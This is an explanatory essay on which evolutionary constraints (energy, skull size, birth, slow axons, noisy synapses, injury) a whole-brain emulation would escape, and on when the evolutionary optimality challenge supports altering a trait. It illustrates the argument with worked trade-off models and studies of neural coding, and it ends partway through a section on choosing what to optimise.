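# Evolutionary constraints on the brain that a digital brain would escape

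## What constrained the evolved brain, and which constraints a computer removes

The human brain evolved under constraints, meaning drawbacks or limits, separate from a trait's own function, that affected which designs survived. It had to run on the energy its owner could find, fit inside a skull, pass through the mother's pelvis at birth, send signals along slow fibres, work with unreliable parts, and survive blows and germs. A brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, would escape many of these constraints but keep the design they shaped. Whether anyone could then improve that design depends on the trait. There may be room for improvement if the trait's current form is a compromise with a limit that no longer applies. But that form may be the best one anyway, or other parts of the brain may have come to depend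 on it.

### Neurons, spikes, axons and synapses

The human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its signals. A neuron adds up its inputs until the voltage across its membrane reaches a threshold, and then it fires a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a millisecond. The spike travels down the axon, a thin fibre, to the synapses. These are the junctions where the neuron releases a chemical transmitter that makes the next cell more likely or less likely to fire. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with use, and most neuroscientists think learning depends largely on those changes.

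*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of synapses in the whole brain at between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion (10^14 to 10^15). Neurons in human cortex and hippocampus typically average only 0.5 to 4 spikes a second at baseline, though some cortical cells reach 10 to 20 or more during a task. Firing rate, the delay before a spike arrives and the amount of noise in a synapse are all parameters, meaning adjustable quantities of a brain or its emulation.

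### Brain emulation by 2026

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to match a brain's outputs, while an emulation matches them by reproducing their internal causes at some chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. If asked about a childhood event that the diary omits, the model will most likely make up a plausible answer, whereas an emulation of the diarist would retrieve the stored memory or report that there is none.

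By that standard, nobody had faithfully emulated any animal by the autumn of 2026. The most complete attempts concern the fruit fly. In 2024 Philip Shiu's team at Berkeley turned the fly's full wiring diagram into a working model of more than 127,000 neurons. The team gave every neuron the same threshold, time constant and synaptic delay, and set the strength of each connection to its number of synapses times one constant for the whole brain. When the researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the resulting activity resembled recordings from real flies. But as Schons points out in *Building Brains on a Computer*, most of the virtual brain stayed silent, and the model did not fly, learn or court.

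Eon Systems, a startup, later announced that it had connected a fly brain emulation to a simulated body. When The Decoder published *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company had released code for the brain model, which Shiu's team had already described, but not the link to the body. A new wiring diagram of the male fly, which includes the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, then prompted many amateur demonstrations. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined those whose code he could find, and most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. "We have not uploaded flies," he wrote. He also noted that a wiring diagram leaves out the exact strength of each synapse, its delay, and the electrical properties of each neuron. A scan therefore cannot yet supply several of the parameters that someone might want to change.

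For the human brain the gap is much wider. The largest piece of human tissue mapped at synaptic resolution is about one cubic millimetre, and by 2025 proofreaders had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. In 2024 a team at Fudan University ran a model with all 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that also run most AI systems), taking about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain time. The team estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one of its members, and the model averaged 600 synapses per neuron, five to ten times fewer than a real neuron has. Schons still thinks it plausible that people now alive will see a human brain running on a computer, probably within a few decades. Until then, evidence about altering such a brain has to come from living brains and much simpler models.

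### The biological constraints

**Energy.** The brain makes up about 2% of body weight and uses about 20% of a resting body's energy. *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (Chirimuuta, 2026) gives the second figure and quotes an estimate of about 17 watts for the brain's power supply. An animal whose brain used more spikes had to forage longer or run a greater risk of starving. A computer replaces this constraint with a need for electricity, probably a great deal of it, which whoever runs the machine supplies. An energy shortage that would have killed the animal would only pause an emulation.

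The skull limits the brain's volume, which is roughly 1,000 to 1,400 cubic centimetres in an adult. An extra axon takes room from something else, and a long axon takes more room than a short one. In a program, a connection is an entry in a table, which takes up the same memory however far apart the two neurons were in the brain. A computer therefore removes the limit on volume, but its memory limits how many connections it can store.

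**Head size at birth.** A newborn's brain has about 30% of its adult volume, and the head around it has to fit through the mother's pelvis, although researchers dispute how much the birth canal determined that size. A computer removes this constraint entirely, because an emulation that starts from a scan of an adult brain doesn't go through birth.

**Conduction speed.** Thin axons without insulation carry spikes at around one metre a second or less, and the thickest insulated ones carry them at around 100 metres a second. The brain is about 167 millimetres long, so a spike would take about 170 milliseconds to travel its length on a slow fibre and under 2 milliseconds on a fast one. An electrical signal in a cable covers the same distance in about a nanosecond. The emulation still delays each spike for as long as the original axon would have taken, but the delay is now a stored number that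 an operator could edit instead of a physical limit. The limited speed of traffic between chips also affects how fast the whole emulation can run.

**Unreliable components.** Neurons and synapses are small enough for the random movements of molecules to disturb them. At many synapses in the cortex and hippocampus, an arriving spike releases transmitter perhaps 10% to 50% of the time. Digital hardware almost always gives the same result for the same calculation, so any randomness in an emulation comes mainly from a random number generator, and the operator can reduce it. A computer weakens the constraint without removing it entirely. Chips fail, and in a machine with thousands of them failures are routine, but engineers can detect most faults and restart from a saved state.

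**Injury and infection.** In anthropologists' records of hunter-gatherers and other small-scale societies, illness, much of it infectious, accounts for roughly 70% of deaths, and accidents and violence account for around a fifth. Past populations no doubt varied, but with shares this large, selection could act strongly through both causes. A computer has no tissue to infect or skull to fracture. An emulation would instead be vulnerable to power cuts, corrupted data, malicious software and the decisions of whoever owns the hardware. Backups, if somebody makes and protects them, would reduce most of these dangers in a way no animal could match.

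### The costs that come with a computer

An emulation uses processor time, memory, communication between chips and electricity. Processor time depends heavily on how much biological detail the model includes. The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, one of the simplest spiking models, tracks a single voltage and a threshold. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it needs as few as 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per millisecond of activity. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which also calculates the currents through different membrane channels, needs from a few hundred to well over a thousand.

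At the scale of a mammal's brain, memory and communication are tighter limits than arithmetic. A simple model of the mouse brain needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. One current GPU could do the arithmetic, but it holds at most 288 gigabytes, so the model has to spread across at least four to seven GPUs. Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* gives a range of 1 to 100 kilobytes for a digital neuron with its synapses. For the 86 billion neurons of a human brain, that is 86 terabytes to 8.6 petabytes, which would fill 300 to 30,000 such GPUs. Schons estimates that a human-scale run would take 20,000 GPUs.

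Once the model spreads over many chips, spikes have to cross between them, and moving data takes up most of the running time. This is the main reason the Fudan model ran 120 times slower than a living brain. Suppose a program simulates the brain in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and all the chips must exchange their spikes before the next step. To match the speed of a living brain, the chips must finish each step's calculation and communication in 100 microseconds. To run a hundred times faster, they must finish in one microsecond, which is about how long a single message between machines in a data centre takes. Communication delays could therefore prevent an emulation from thinking a hundred times faster than a brain, even without slow axons.

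The price of a spike also survives in a new form. Take a brain with 10^14 synapses in which the average neuron fires once a second. Each spike reaches all the synapses on that neuron's axon, so the brain as a whole produces about

10^14 synapses × 1 spike per second = 10^14 synaptic events per second.

An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a spike arrives there. Raising the average firing rate tenfold means processing 10^15 synaptic events a second and sending ten times as many spikes between chips. The total computing resources needed still increase, but by less than a factor of ten, because each neuron's voltage needs updating whether or not the neuron fires, and the memory requirement stays the same.

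A program can avoid most of the extra computation for each spike by updating every synapse at every time step, whether or not a spike arrives. At 10,000 steps a second, this takes 10^18 updates a second at any firing rate. Additional spikes then add little work beyond the traffic between chips, but at one spike a second the program makes 10,000 times as many updates as the event-driven method. The saving in arithmetic is smaller, because an event-driven update has to work out how the synapse has changed since its last spike. If that takes about 100 operations, against about 8 for a routine update, the event-driven method does roughly 800 times less synaptic arithmetic at one spike a second, and 80 times less at ten. An operator who wants to save money therefore has good reason to choose the event-driven method, which Zanichelli and colleagues also recommend developing. Because that method's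 computation grows with the number of spikes, the operator then also has a reason to keep spikes rare.

All of this takes electricity. Chirimuuta quotes a comparison between the brain's 17 watts and a large computing cluster's 2 megawatts. The quoted passage puts the difference at up to six orders of magnitude, but the two figures give a ratio of about 120,000, which is five. At 700 watts each, a typical rating for a data-centre chip, Schons's 20,000 GPUs would draw 14 megawatts, more than that cluster.

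Chirimuuta, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, argues that the disparity arises because the brain's processes exploit specific properties of living cells, including the shapes and binding behaviour of the molecules that carry chemical signals. A system that reproduces the same processes in another material loses that efficiency, and may need so much energy that the project is no longer feasible. If she is right, energy could constrain an emulation more severely than it constrained the brain. Her claim is about feasibility in practice, and she deliberately leaves aside future breakthroughs in power generation or computing machinery. Her argument is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that emulation will need little energy than to doubt that someone will eventually supply the energy it needs.

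### A copy of the finished design

Copying a brain into a computer relaxes the constraints the brain evolved under, meaning that it weakens or removes them but keeps the design they shaped. If scarce food kept firing rates low, the emulation will start with low firing rates, whatever electricity costs, because its builders fit the model to recordings of neurons that fire slowly. If limited space in the skull kept long connections scarce, they will be just as scarce in the emulation's table of connections, where a longer connection takes up no more room than a short one. A fear of injury will also remain, even in an emulation that has backups.

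Zanichelli and colleagues describe recorded firing rates, spike timing and responses to disturbance as benchmarks that an emulation has to match. By those benchmarks, doubling the firing rates would make an emulation worse. Any improvement departs from the original, so it has to be judged by some other standard.

People might want such departures for several reasons: better memory, quicker thought, less fatigue, relief from pain that no longer protects anything, or a lower running cost. A sceptical case from 2026 adds an economic reason. Evolution worked under severe physical limits, chemistry restricted the learning rules available to it, and much of the brain's activity serves functions that abstract thought does not need. A faithful copy would keep all these inefficiencies. It would probably arrive after AI systems that can do the same work, and it would occupy tens of thousands of chips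 that could instead run a thousand or more copies of such a system. On this view, an unmodified emulation could not compete with purpose-built AI for cognitive work. The cost estimates are rough, and the conclusion matters little to someone who wants to be emulated for their own sake, but for anyone who hopes emulations will do useful work, alteration looks almost necessary. The same case also includes a warning against alteration. Common drugs and lost sleep already change mood, learning and memory, and making a person much more intelligent would be a far larger intervention than either.

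## The argument from a removed constraint to a safe change

Nobody understands the brain well enough to redesign it from scratch, so anyone who wants to alter an emulation needs another reason to expect a particular change to help. The brain's evolutionary history may provide one if a trait's present level was a compromise with a constraint that a computer removes. Philosophers developed this reasoning for drugs and genetic changes in living people, and much of it also applies to emulations.

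### The evolutionary optimality challenge

Medicine often fails even to repair the body, so it seems rash to expect that anyone could improve a healthy one. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, accept that this worry has some merit. They suggest that anyone who proposes an enhancement should first answer what they call the evolutionary optimality challenge: if the change would be an improvement, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" They define an enhancement as anything that raises some part of the body or mind above its normal healthy level or adds a new capacity. A drug that made people sweat more in the heat would therefore count as an enhancement, even if this was undesirable.

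Yudkowsky (1996) had already claimed, in *Algernon's Law*, that any simple, major enhancement to human intelligence must be a net evolutionary disadvantage. If a small genetic change could make people much cleverer without any drawback, it would probably have spread long ago. In a story by Daniel Keyes, Algernon is a laboratory mouse whose surgically raised intelligence doesn't last. Bostrom and Sandberg later worked out when an evolutionary disadvantage need not worry anyone. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) revised their account and sorted the possible answers to the challenge into altered tradeoffs, evolutionary incapacity and value discordance.

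An altered tradeoff is a difference between the conditions people evolved in and the conditions they live in now. A scarce resource, such as food, has become plentiful, or people face different demands, such as reading for hours at a time. People who could never design a brain might still manage to adjust one to new conditions, just as a mechanic who could never design a car can fit one with winter tyres.

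Evolutionary incapacity covers improvements that natural selection could not reach, or has not reached yet. No animal could grow silicon chips to help its neurons. Selection can also get stuck. A smaller appendix is more prone to inflammation, so a population may be unable to lose the organ gradually, even if people would be better off without it. Selection is also slow. A recessive mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% needs about 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it. Bostrom and colleagues add that evolution must have been unable to produce the result itself, not just one way of achieving it. Backups of an emulation meet that condition, since no animal could store a copy of its brain. A higher firing rate does not, because mutations that alter a neuron's membrane channels can change how often the neuron fires.

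Value discordance means that what people want differs from what helped their ancestors leave descendants. Contraception is the clearest example. Anyone who cites value discordance to defend a change has to say how the change would have reduced fitness, and then judge that the loss is acceptable. An unidentified loss might be a serious illness that appears years later. Bostrom and colleagues mention the "Doogie" mice, which geneticists engineered to have better memories and which also turned out to be more sensitive to pain.

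### Examples from the brain

Most of Bostrom and Sandberg's brain examples are altered tradeoffs. The brain, heart, gut, kidneys and liver together use 70% of a resting body's energy, so a larger brain meant smaller organs elsewhere or more time spent finding food. The problem was worse early in life, because a newborn's brain uses about 60% of its energy. A longer period of growth after birth could have eased both this problem and the limit the birth canal places on head size, but growing up slowly was far more dangerous for a hunter-gatherer than it is today.

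Food is now plentiful in rich countries, and surgeons can deliver babies by caesarean section. Bostrom and Sandberg therefore think that three hypothetical changes would meet the challenge: slightly more brain growth before birth, slightly longer brain growth in infancy, and more available mental energy. Many people would happily burn more calories if that were the only drawback of having more mental energy.

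The evidence that a larger brain would help is weaker than the evidence that it used to be a burden. The 2021 version cites a correlation of about 0.4 between brain size and cognitive ability in humans, which accounts for about 16% of the variation in ability between people. The correlation also comes from brains that grew naturally, with all their parts developing together, so it cannot show what would happen if someone enlarged one part of a finished brain.

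In other examples, the demands on the brain have changed. Hunter-gatherers had to notice predators at the edge of vision and rarely had to concentrate on a page of symbols, while people who work at desks have roughly the opposite needs. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a greater capacity for abstract thought could be worth having even if it left less cortex for smell, navigation or detecting movement. Stimulants such as methylphenidate already produce a similar trade-off, increasing sustained focus but reducing relaxed, wandering thought. In these cases the person still gives something up, but it is something that has become less useful.

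Sleep is their main example of a case that calls for caution. Sleep saves energy, but it also has other functions, which scientists understand poorly. If those functions explain why people sleep as much as they do, cheap food is no reason to stay awake longer, even though stimulants make that possible. Evidence about what sleep does for a brain will matter a great deal for emulations, which have no muscles to rest and no food to save.

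The confidence an answer gives depends on how good the evolutionary explanation is. Bostrom and colleagues advise great caution when there is no plausible explanation, unless other evidence, such as long experience or animal experiments, is reassuring. If the best explanation implies that the change would do harm, they see strong reason to expect it to fail. When several explanations conflict, people can weigh the probabilities or look for more evidence. Even a convincing explanation of why evolution would have missed a real improvement removes only one ground for suspicion because, as they write, "there might be more than one sufficient reason" why a trait did not evolve. They want the challenge to supplement clinical trials and knowledge of mechanisms.

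### Four premises about an emulation

Someone altering an emulation usually wants more than permission to try. They want a safe change, one that leaves the emulation's existing abilities, character and values intact apart from the intended improvement. To get from a removed constraint to a safe change, they need an argument like this:

1. The trait's present value balanced a benefit against a cost.
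2. Running the brain on a computer removes the cost.
3. More of the trait would still bring a benefit.
4. Nothing else in the brain depends on the trait's present value.

Therefore an operator can safely increase the trait.

The argument for raising firing rates in an emulation starts with a claim about the past, that scarce energy kept the rates low, and a claim about computers, that an emulation escapes this scarcity. It also needs two claims about how the brain works now: that neurons would do their jobs better if they fired more often, and that no other part of the brain relies on them firing as rarely as they do. It is easy to go from the history to the conclusion without checking either of these last two claims. The same reasoning can support reducing a trait if the constraint once made a high level of it necessary.

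### The trade-off in numbers

Let *x* be the amount of a trait, *B(x)* the benefit it brings and *C(x)* its cost, with both measured in the same units. While one more unit adds more benefit than cost, selection favours an increase. Once it adds more cost than benefit, selection favours a decrease. If nothing else interferes, the population tends to settle where the two are equal:

marginal benefit = marginal cost, or *B′(x) = C′(x)*.

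"Marginal" means the change that comes from a small increase in *x*. Suppose the benefit is *x − x²/20*, so that each extra unit helps less than the last, and the cost is *0.6x*. The marginal benefit is then *1 − x/10* and the marginal cost is 0.6. They are equal at *x* = 4. If the cost disappears, increasing *x* helps until the marginal benefit reaches zero, at *x* = 10. The benefit there is 5.0, compared with 3.2 at *x* = 4.

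So far the example supports a large change. But suppose the brain has a second part that works best when *x* is 4, perhaps a downstream neuron whose threshold suits the amount of input it normally receives. If this part stays as it is, any departure from 4 causes a mismatch, with a penalty of *0.1(x − 4)²*.

| Value of *x* | Benefit alone | Benefit minus the original cost | Benefit minus the mismatch, original cost gone |
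|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| 8 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 5.0 | −1.0 | 1.4 |

Moving *x* to 10 now lowers the result from 3.2 to 1.4. While the second part stays fixed, moving *x* to 6 helps most, and any value above 8 is worse than no change. If the operator can also adjust the second part to work best at 10, the mismatch disappears and moving *x* to 10 can give the full benefit of 5.0. Adjusting the dependent parts along with the trait is called retuning.

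The mismatch has no effect at the evolved value. Under the original energy constraint, selection would have settled at 4 with or without the second part. An observer who knew that energy had held the trait at 4, and that this constraint was gone, could not tell which of the two brains they had. Yet raising the trait to 10 would greatly improve one brain and make the other much worse. The trait's history therefore cannot establish that nothing else depends on it.

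Small steps are safer in this example because the mismatch grows with the square of the change. A small first increase adds benefit at a rate of 0.6 per unit and causes almost no mismatch. With other kinds of dependence, small steps can also do harm. For example, if the mismatch took away 0.8 for every unit of departure from 4, even the smallest increase would do more harm than good.

### Where each premise can fail

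It is hard to show that a cost determined a trait's level. Everything in the brain uses energy, so an energy cost is easy to find for any trait, including those whose level depends on something else. Biologists use the term adaptationism for the assumption that every trait is a well-tuned adaptation. In *Breaking Evolution's Chains* (2011), the philosophers Powell and Buchanan stress how severely constraints limit what unguided evolution can achieve, though they find some truth in appeals to the wisdom of nature. Bostrom and colleagues name them as critics who think the challenge assumes too much optimality, and reply that they themselves are looking for the ways evolution falls short. They say that someone who overestimates how good evolved designs are will raise too many false alarms, but can be more confident about a change that still passes.

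That reply works better for warnings than for recommendations. In the altered-tradeoffs answer, the choice of which way to move the trait depends on the assumption that selection found the right balance. Suppose the trait in the numerical example had ended up at 12 for some unrelated reason. Removing the cost would still make 10 the best value, so the operator should reduce the trait. Someone who assumed that the cost must have held the trait down would increase it and make the emulation worse.

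The penalty may also shrink without disappearing. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, a forum survey of ways to make people cleverer, treats a higher metabolic demand as barely a drawback today. In an event-driven simulation, though, every extra spike still takes some computation. If the penalty in the example fell from 0.6 per unit to 0.2, the best value would be 8, not the 10 that would be best with no penalty. The operator would have to know the new penalty as well as the old one.

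Whether more of the trait would help once its drawback is gone depends partly on how the benefit changes as the trait increases. If the benefit rises smoothly and selection balanced it against the drawback, a little more of the trait must have been useful, since otherwise there would have been nothing to balance. A large increase might still not help. Benefits also do not always rise smoothly. Suppose each unit of the trait adds 1 to the benefit up to four units, and further units add nothing because the task is already complete. If each unit also has a drawback that subtracts 0.6, selection settles at four units. Removing that drawback would not make a fifth unit useful.

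People who disagree about how tightly an organism's parts fit together also disagree about the claim that nothing else depends on the trait. Allen Buchanan, whom The New Atlantis quotes, rejects the picture of a human being as "a delicately balanced, harmonious whole". He thinks people who hold it are almost bound to expect any attempted improvement to end in disaster. Brains can survive enormous disturbances, which supports his view. Some children lead fairly independent lives after surgeons remove or disconnect an entire hemisphere. But those children usually have lasting weakness on one side of the body and lose part of their field of vision, and their brains need time to reorganise. An emulation that can learn might also adjust to a change in one of its parameters. But its memories, habits or temperament could change as it adjusted, and a safe change has to preserve them. Evidence that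 a brain can cope with a change is therefore weaker than evidence that nothing depended on the original value.

### Four kinds of trait

Some traits are constraint artifacts, meaning that a different value of the trait would be better if the constraint were absent. Bostrom and Sandberg give the example of appetite and fat storage. When food supplies were unreliable, it made sense to crave rich food and store the surplus. Where food is always available, many people's bodies maintain more fat than is good for them, and a lower set-point would probably suit them better. But weight loss can itself carry risks, and we cannot tell from the evolutionary explanation which way of lowering the set-point would be safest.

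A functional optimum would remain best for the task without the constraint. One example is how long to keep trying one approach before switching to another. Suppose someone has to name as many animals as possible and thinks of five farm animals in the first ten seconds, two more in the next ten and one in the ten after that. Moving to a new category takes five seconds. If every category goes the same way, switching after ten seconds gives 20 names a minute, while staying for twenty gives about 17 and staying for thirty gives about 14. Unlimited energy would not make staying longer worthwhile, because each category would still run out of easy answers. An operator who increased an emulation's focus, thinking that only energy use had limited it, could make the emulation worse at this kind of search.

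When a trait is co-adapted, other parts have come to depend on its present value, whatever first set that value. The Association for Psychological Science's *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?* notes that being eight feet tall might be nice, but most hearts could not pump blood that high. Making people much taller would therefore require strengthening their hearts as well. In an emulation, the dependent part might be a synapse that adapted during childhood to signals of a certain strength, so the dependence need not be genetic.

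The remaining kind is a by-product, which exists because it is linked to something else that selection favoured. One variant of the APOE gene, called ε4, raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease but lowers the incidence of childhood diarrhoea. Selection may have kept the variant because it helped children survive, and the Alzheimer's risk came with it. The sensible question is therefore whether someone can separate the harmful effect from the useful one, not what benefit the disease itself once brought. Bostrom and colleagues suggest keeping the variant active early in life and silencing it later.

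A trait can belong to more than one of these groups. In the numerical example with a mismatch, the value of 4 is a constraint artifact because 6 would be better without the constraint. It is also co-adapted because raising it to 10 causes harm unless the second part changes too. An operator would need to consider both facts to change the value safely.

Evolutionary history is a poor guide to these distinctions. A commenter on the forum post *The Evolutionary Heuristic and Rationality Techniques* had spent half a thesis on Bostrom and Sandberg's method. His main objection was that it examines how a trait evolved and neglects the causes that make the trait work now, which are often hard to learn from its history. This is a fair objection to anyone who treats the history as sufficient. History can suggest which traits to test first, but only experiments or models that change a trait can show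 what depends on it.

### Several constraints on one trait

A trait may have been a compromise among several constraints, and a computer may remove only some of them. Bostrom and Sandberg describe this problem in the immune system. Immune activity takes energy, and in humans each degree of fever raises resting metabolism by about 13%. Plentiful food is therefore a reason for the body to fight disease more vigorously, but a lower risk of infection is a reason to do so less. The immune system may also attack the body's own tissue, and plentiful food does not remove that danger, so the food supply alone does not determine how active the immune system should be.

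The numerical example shows how much harm missing a constraint can do. If we leave out the mismatch and suppose that the original cost of 0.6 per unit consisted of 0.2 for energy and 0.4 for a risk of seizures, a computer removes only the energy cost. The best value is then 6, where the result is 1.8, compared with 1.6 at the evolved value of 4. An operator who correctly saw that the energy constraint was gone, but thought energy was the whole cost, would choose 10. The result there is only 1.0, so the change would harm the emulation.

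Several constraints can also keep a trait at its present value at the same time. If either of two costs would have been enough to stop the trait from increasing, then after one is removed, the other would still stop it. Finding one good reason for the present value is therefore enough to meet the evolutionary optimality challenge, but not to show that a change is safe. That requires knowing every reason that still applies.

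### Fitness and the standard for judging a mind

The benefit in the trade-off formula is a contribution to fitness, roughly how many descendants an animal leaves. People judge minds by other standards. Bostrom and Sandberg list happiness, friendship, honesty, fairness and freedom from severe pain among the traits that might be good for a person or for society. Selection favoured these traits only as far as they helped animals reproduce.

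Because of this difference, some changes could be beneficial even when no constraint has been removed. People quickly get used to good fortune and start wanting more, which probably kept their ancestors from becoming complacent. Raising someone's usual level of happiness could therefore be good for them even if it would have reduced their fitness, in the past or today. Bostrom and Sandberg also give the example of greater compassion. It may have been a disadvantage because compassionate people were less able to make credible threats and more likely to spare an enemy, but many people would welcome those effects.

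Removing the cost that limited a trait doesn't guarantee that more of the trait would be an improvement, because what increases fitness may not be what people value. Aggression can win status and mates, and the risk of injury helps limit it. A computer removes that risk, so more aggression would be better by the standard of fitness, but hardly anyone would call the result a better mind. An operator has to replace the evolutionary benefit with one that people care about, and then work out again whether more of the trait would increase it.

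People may disagree about what that benefit is. Bostrom and Sandberg distinguish what is good for an individual from what is good for society, and whoever pays for an emulation's hardware has interests too. A company might want an emulated worker to concentrate for longer, but the worker might value the wandering thoughts that would be lost and see the change as damage to their character, even if they performed better on every test.

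## How to tell a compromise from a functional optimum

Neurons may fire rarely because food was scarce, which would be a reason to raise the rates in an emulation, or because they work best that way, which would be a reason to leave the rates alone. The firing rates themselves fit either explanation. Researchers have four main ways to test such explanations. They can compare species that face different constraints, build mathematical models with and without a penalty for using resources, tighten or relieve a constraint in a living animal, or break one in a model of a real circuit.

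### The dispute over adaptive stories

In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin accused their colleagues of explaining too many traits as adaptations. Their main example was the cathedral of San Marco in Venice, where a dome rests on rounded arches. This structure necessarily leaves tapering spaces, called spandrels, between the arches. The mosaics in them fit so well that a visitor might mistakenly think the builders made the spaces for the pictures. Gould and Lewontin thought biologists made the same mistake when they invented a purpose for every trait and replaced each failed story with another.

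Geoffrey Parker and John Maynard Smith defended optimality models in 1990. In their view, a modeller assumes that selection has favoured the best available option, and tests specific claims about what the options were, what the animal gained from each and what limited it. The model does not test whether animals are optimal in general. If its prediction is wrong, at least one of the specific claims is wrong. This makes adaptive explanations testable, but a modeller can keep revising the claims until the prediction fits.

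The physicist William Bialek calls Gould and Lewontin's argument "a caution not an objection". In *Optimization principles, revisited* (2026), he says that anyone who thinks an organism maximises something should measure it, calculate the physical limit and show that the organism comes close. The task must also be hard, because if most random designs would do well, a good score is weak evidence of selection. For example, many shapes could hold a mosaic, but only a few could hold up the dome.

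### Comparing species

An insect's compound eye meets Bialek's standard. It has many small lenses, each pointing in a slightly different direction. Narrower lenses let more of them fit on the head, which makes the image finer, but light spreads out more as it passes through a narrow lens, which blurs the image. If a lens has width *d* on a head of radius *R*, it covers an angle of about *d/R*. Light of wavelength *λ* blurs over an angle of about *λ/d*. The image is sharpest when the two are about equal:

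*d/R = λ/d*, so *d = √(λR)*.

For green light (wavelength 0.0005 millimetres) and a head with a radius of one millimetre, the best lens is about 0.022 millimetres wide. If the head has four times the radius, the best lens is twice as wide. In 1952 Horace Barlow published measurements of insects from a Cambridge museum. Across many species, lens width did increase with the square root of head size.

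The width of an insect's lenses seems to be a constraint artifact, since an insect with more room on its head would see better with wider lenses. If insects had lenses of the same width regardless of head size, that width would more likely be a functional optimum. To test a trait such as firing rate in the same way, we could compare species that find food easily with species that struggle to find it.

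But species differ in many ways at once. Insects active in dim light need wider lenses to catch enough of it, and motion blur cancels the benefit of narrow lenses for fast fliers. Bialek expects large, slow insects in bright sunlight to come closest to the calculated limit, and says this is roughly what happens. Related species may also share a trait because they inherited it from a common ancestor, even if it no longer suits them all equally well.

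### Models with and without a cost

Every brain needs energy, so no species can show what a brain would be like if energy use didn't matter, but a mathematical model can. The modeller works out the best value of a trait for some task, once with a penalty for energy use and once without. If the trait's real value is best only with the penalty, the trait is probably a constraint artifact. If it is best even without the penalty, the trait looks like a functional optimum. *Optimization in Visual Motion Estimation* relies on the similar idea that a biological feature probably helps with a task if it appears in a model optimised for that task. Researchers also train artificial networks with and without biological limits for this reason.

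A study of the visual cortex shows that the answer can be less simple. In 2019 Carsen Stringer's team recorded many neurons at once in mice looking at images. The team broke the neurons' joint activity into separate patterns and ranked them by how much each varied from image to image. The variance of the *n*th pattern was roughly proportional to *1/n^α* (a power law). For natural images the exponent *α* was close to 1, so the tenth pattern varied about a tenth as much as the first.

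A smaller exponent gives more weight to fine detail. Stringer's team proved that the code stops being smooth below a critical exponent of *1 + 2/D*, where *D* is the number of dimensions in the stimulus. Two almost identical images can then produce very different activity. The measured exponents were close to this critical value, so researchers suspected that the brain was capturing as much detail as it could without making its code fragile. If so, the exponent would be a functional optimum regardless of how scarce energy was.

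Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025), in *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information in an optimal fashion*, checked whether the code really does get worse below the critical exponent. In their simplest model, neurons encode a single angle, such as the tilt of a line, so *D* is 1 and the critical exponent is 3. Random noise disturbs the angle before it reaches the neurons, with strength *σ₁*, and also disturbs each neuron separately, with strength *σ₀*. Tatsukawa and Teramae measured performance by Fisher information, which is higher when the best possible decoder can estimate the angle with a smaller error. For a very large population of neurons, it is

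*I = S / (σ₀² + σ₁²S)*, where *S = 1 + 1/2^(α−2) + 1/3^(α−2) + …*

When the exponent *α* is 3 or less, *S* grows without limit as the population gets larger, and the information approaches *1/σ₁²*, the maximum that the noise in the angle allows. If both noise strengths are 0.01, this maximum is 10,000. The information is about 6,200 when *α* is 4 and about 5,500 when it is 5. Exponents above 3 therefore make the code less precise, but exponents below 3 do not, even though the code is no longer smooth.

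Tatsukawa and Teramae explain that the broad patterns survive in such a code, so a good decoder can rely on them and ignore the erratic fine detail. They tested this by removing neurons from the model. The decoder stayed accurate until few neurons were left if they first removed those that carried the finest detail, but it lost accuracy much sooner if they started with those that carried the broadest patterns.

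They then added a penalty for energy use, measured by the average squared activity of all the neurons. In relative units, energy use is about 1.64 at an exponent of 2, 1.20 at 3 and 1.08 at 4. Raising the exponent towards 3 saves energy without losing information, but raising it further loses information. Unless the energy penalty outweighs the information, the best exponent is exactly 3. In models with more dimensions, the best exponent is again the critical one.

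In this model, energy explains why the exponent has its particular value, but no other value would be better even with unlimited energy. Lowering the exponent in an emulation would not improve precision and would create more activity to compute. So although the trait evolved under an energy constraint that an emulation would escape, that is not a reason to change it.

The model assumes that noise is small, uses a crude measure of energy, and assumes the power law without explaining it. Pospisil and Pillow later reanalysed the recordings and found two slopes, with an exponent of about 0.5 for the first ten patterns and about 1.2 for the rest. Tatsukawa and Teramae report that with two slopes, information still rises as the exponents fall. But if the brain has no single exponent, a close match between one exponent and the critical value is weaker evidence that energy set the exponent.

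*Design principles for cost functions in optimal sensory coding* (Koren and Panzeri, 2026) compares two versions of a network of spiking neurons, one optimised for accuracy alone and the other for both accuracy and low energy use. The two networks followed a changing signal about equally well. The one without an energy cost had less internal noise, weaker inhibition and slightly higher firing rates. Its spike counts also varied less from trial to trial, with a variance about half the mean, whereas in the other network the two were nearly equal, as they are in the real sensory cortex. This is evidence that an energy cost affects how variable neurons are. But since both networks were about equally accurate, the result doesn't show that removing the variability would help much.

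### Choosing what to optimise

These models depend on what the modeller counts as good performance. Park and Pillow (2026), in *Bayesian efficient coding*, show how much this choice matters with three ways of encoding a stimulus that varies in two dimensions, which could be an object's horizontal and vertical position. Before the neurons respond, the uncertainty is 10 in each direction. Each encoder reduces it differently:

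| Encoder | Remaining uncertainty | Product | Sum | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 10 | **10** | 11 | 101 |
| B | 2 and 7 | 14 | **9** | 53 |
| C | 5 and 5 | 25 | 10 | **50** |

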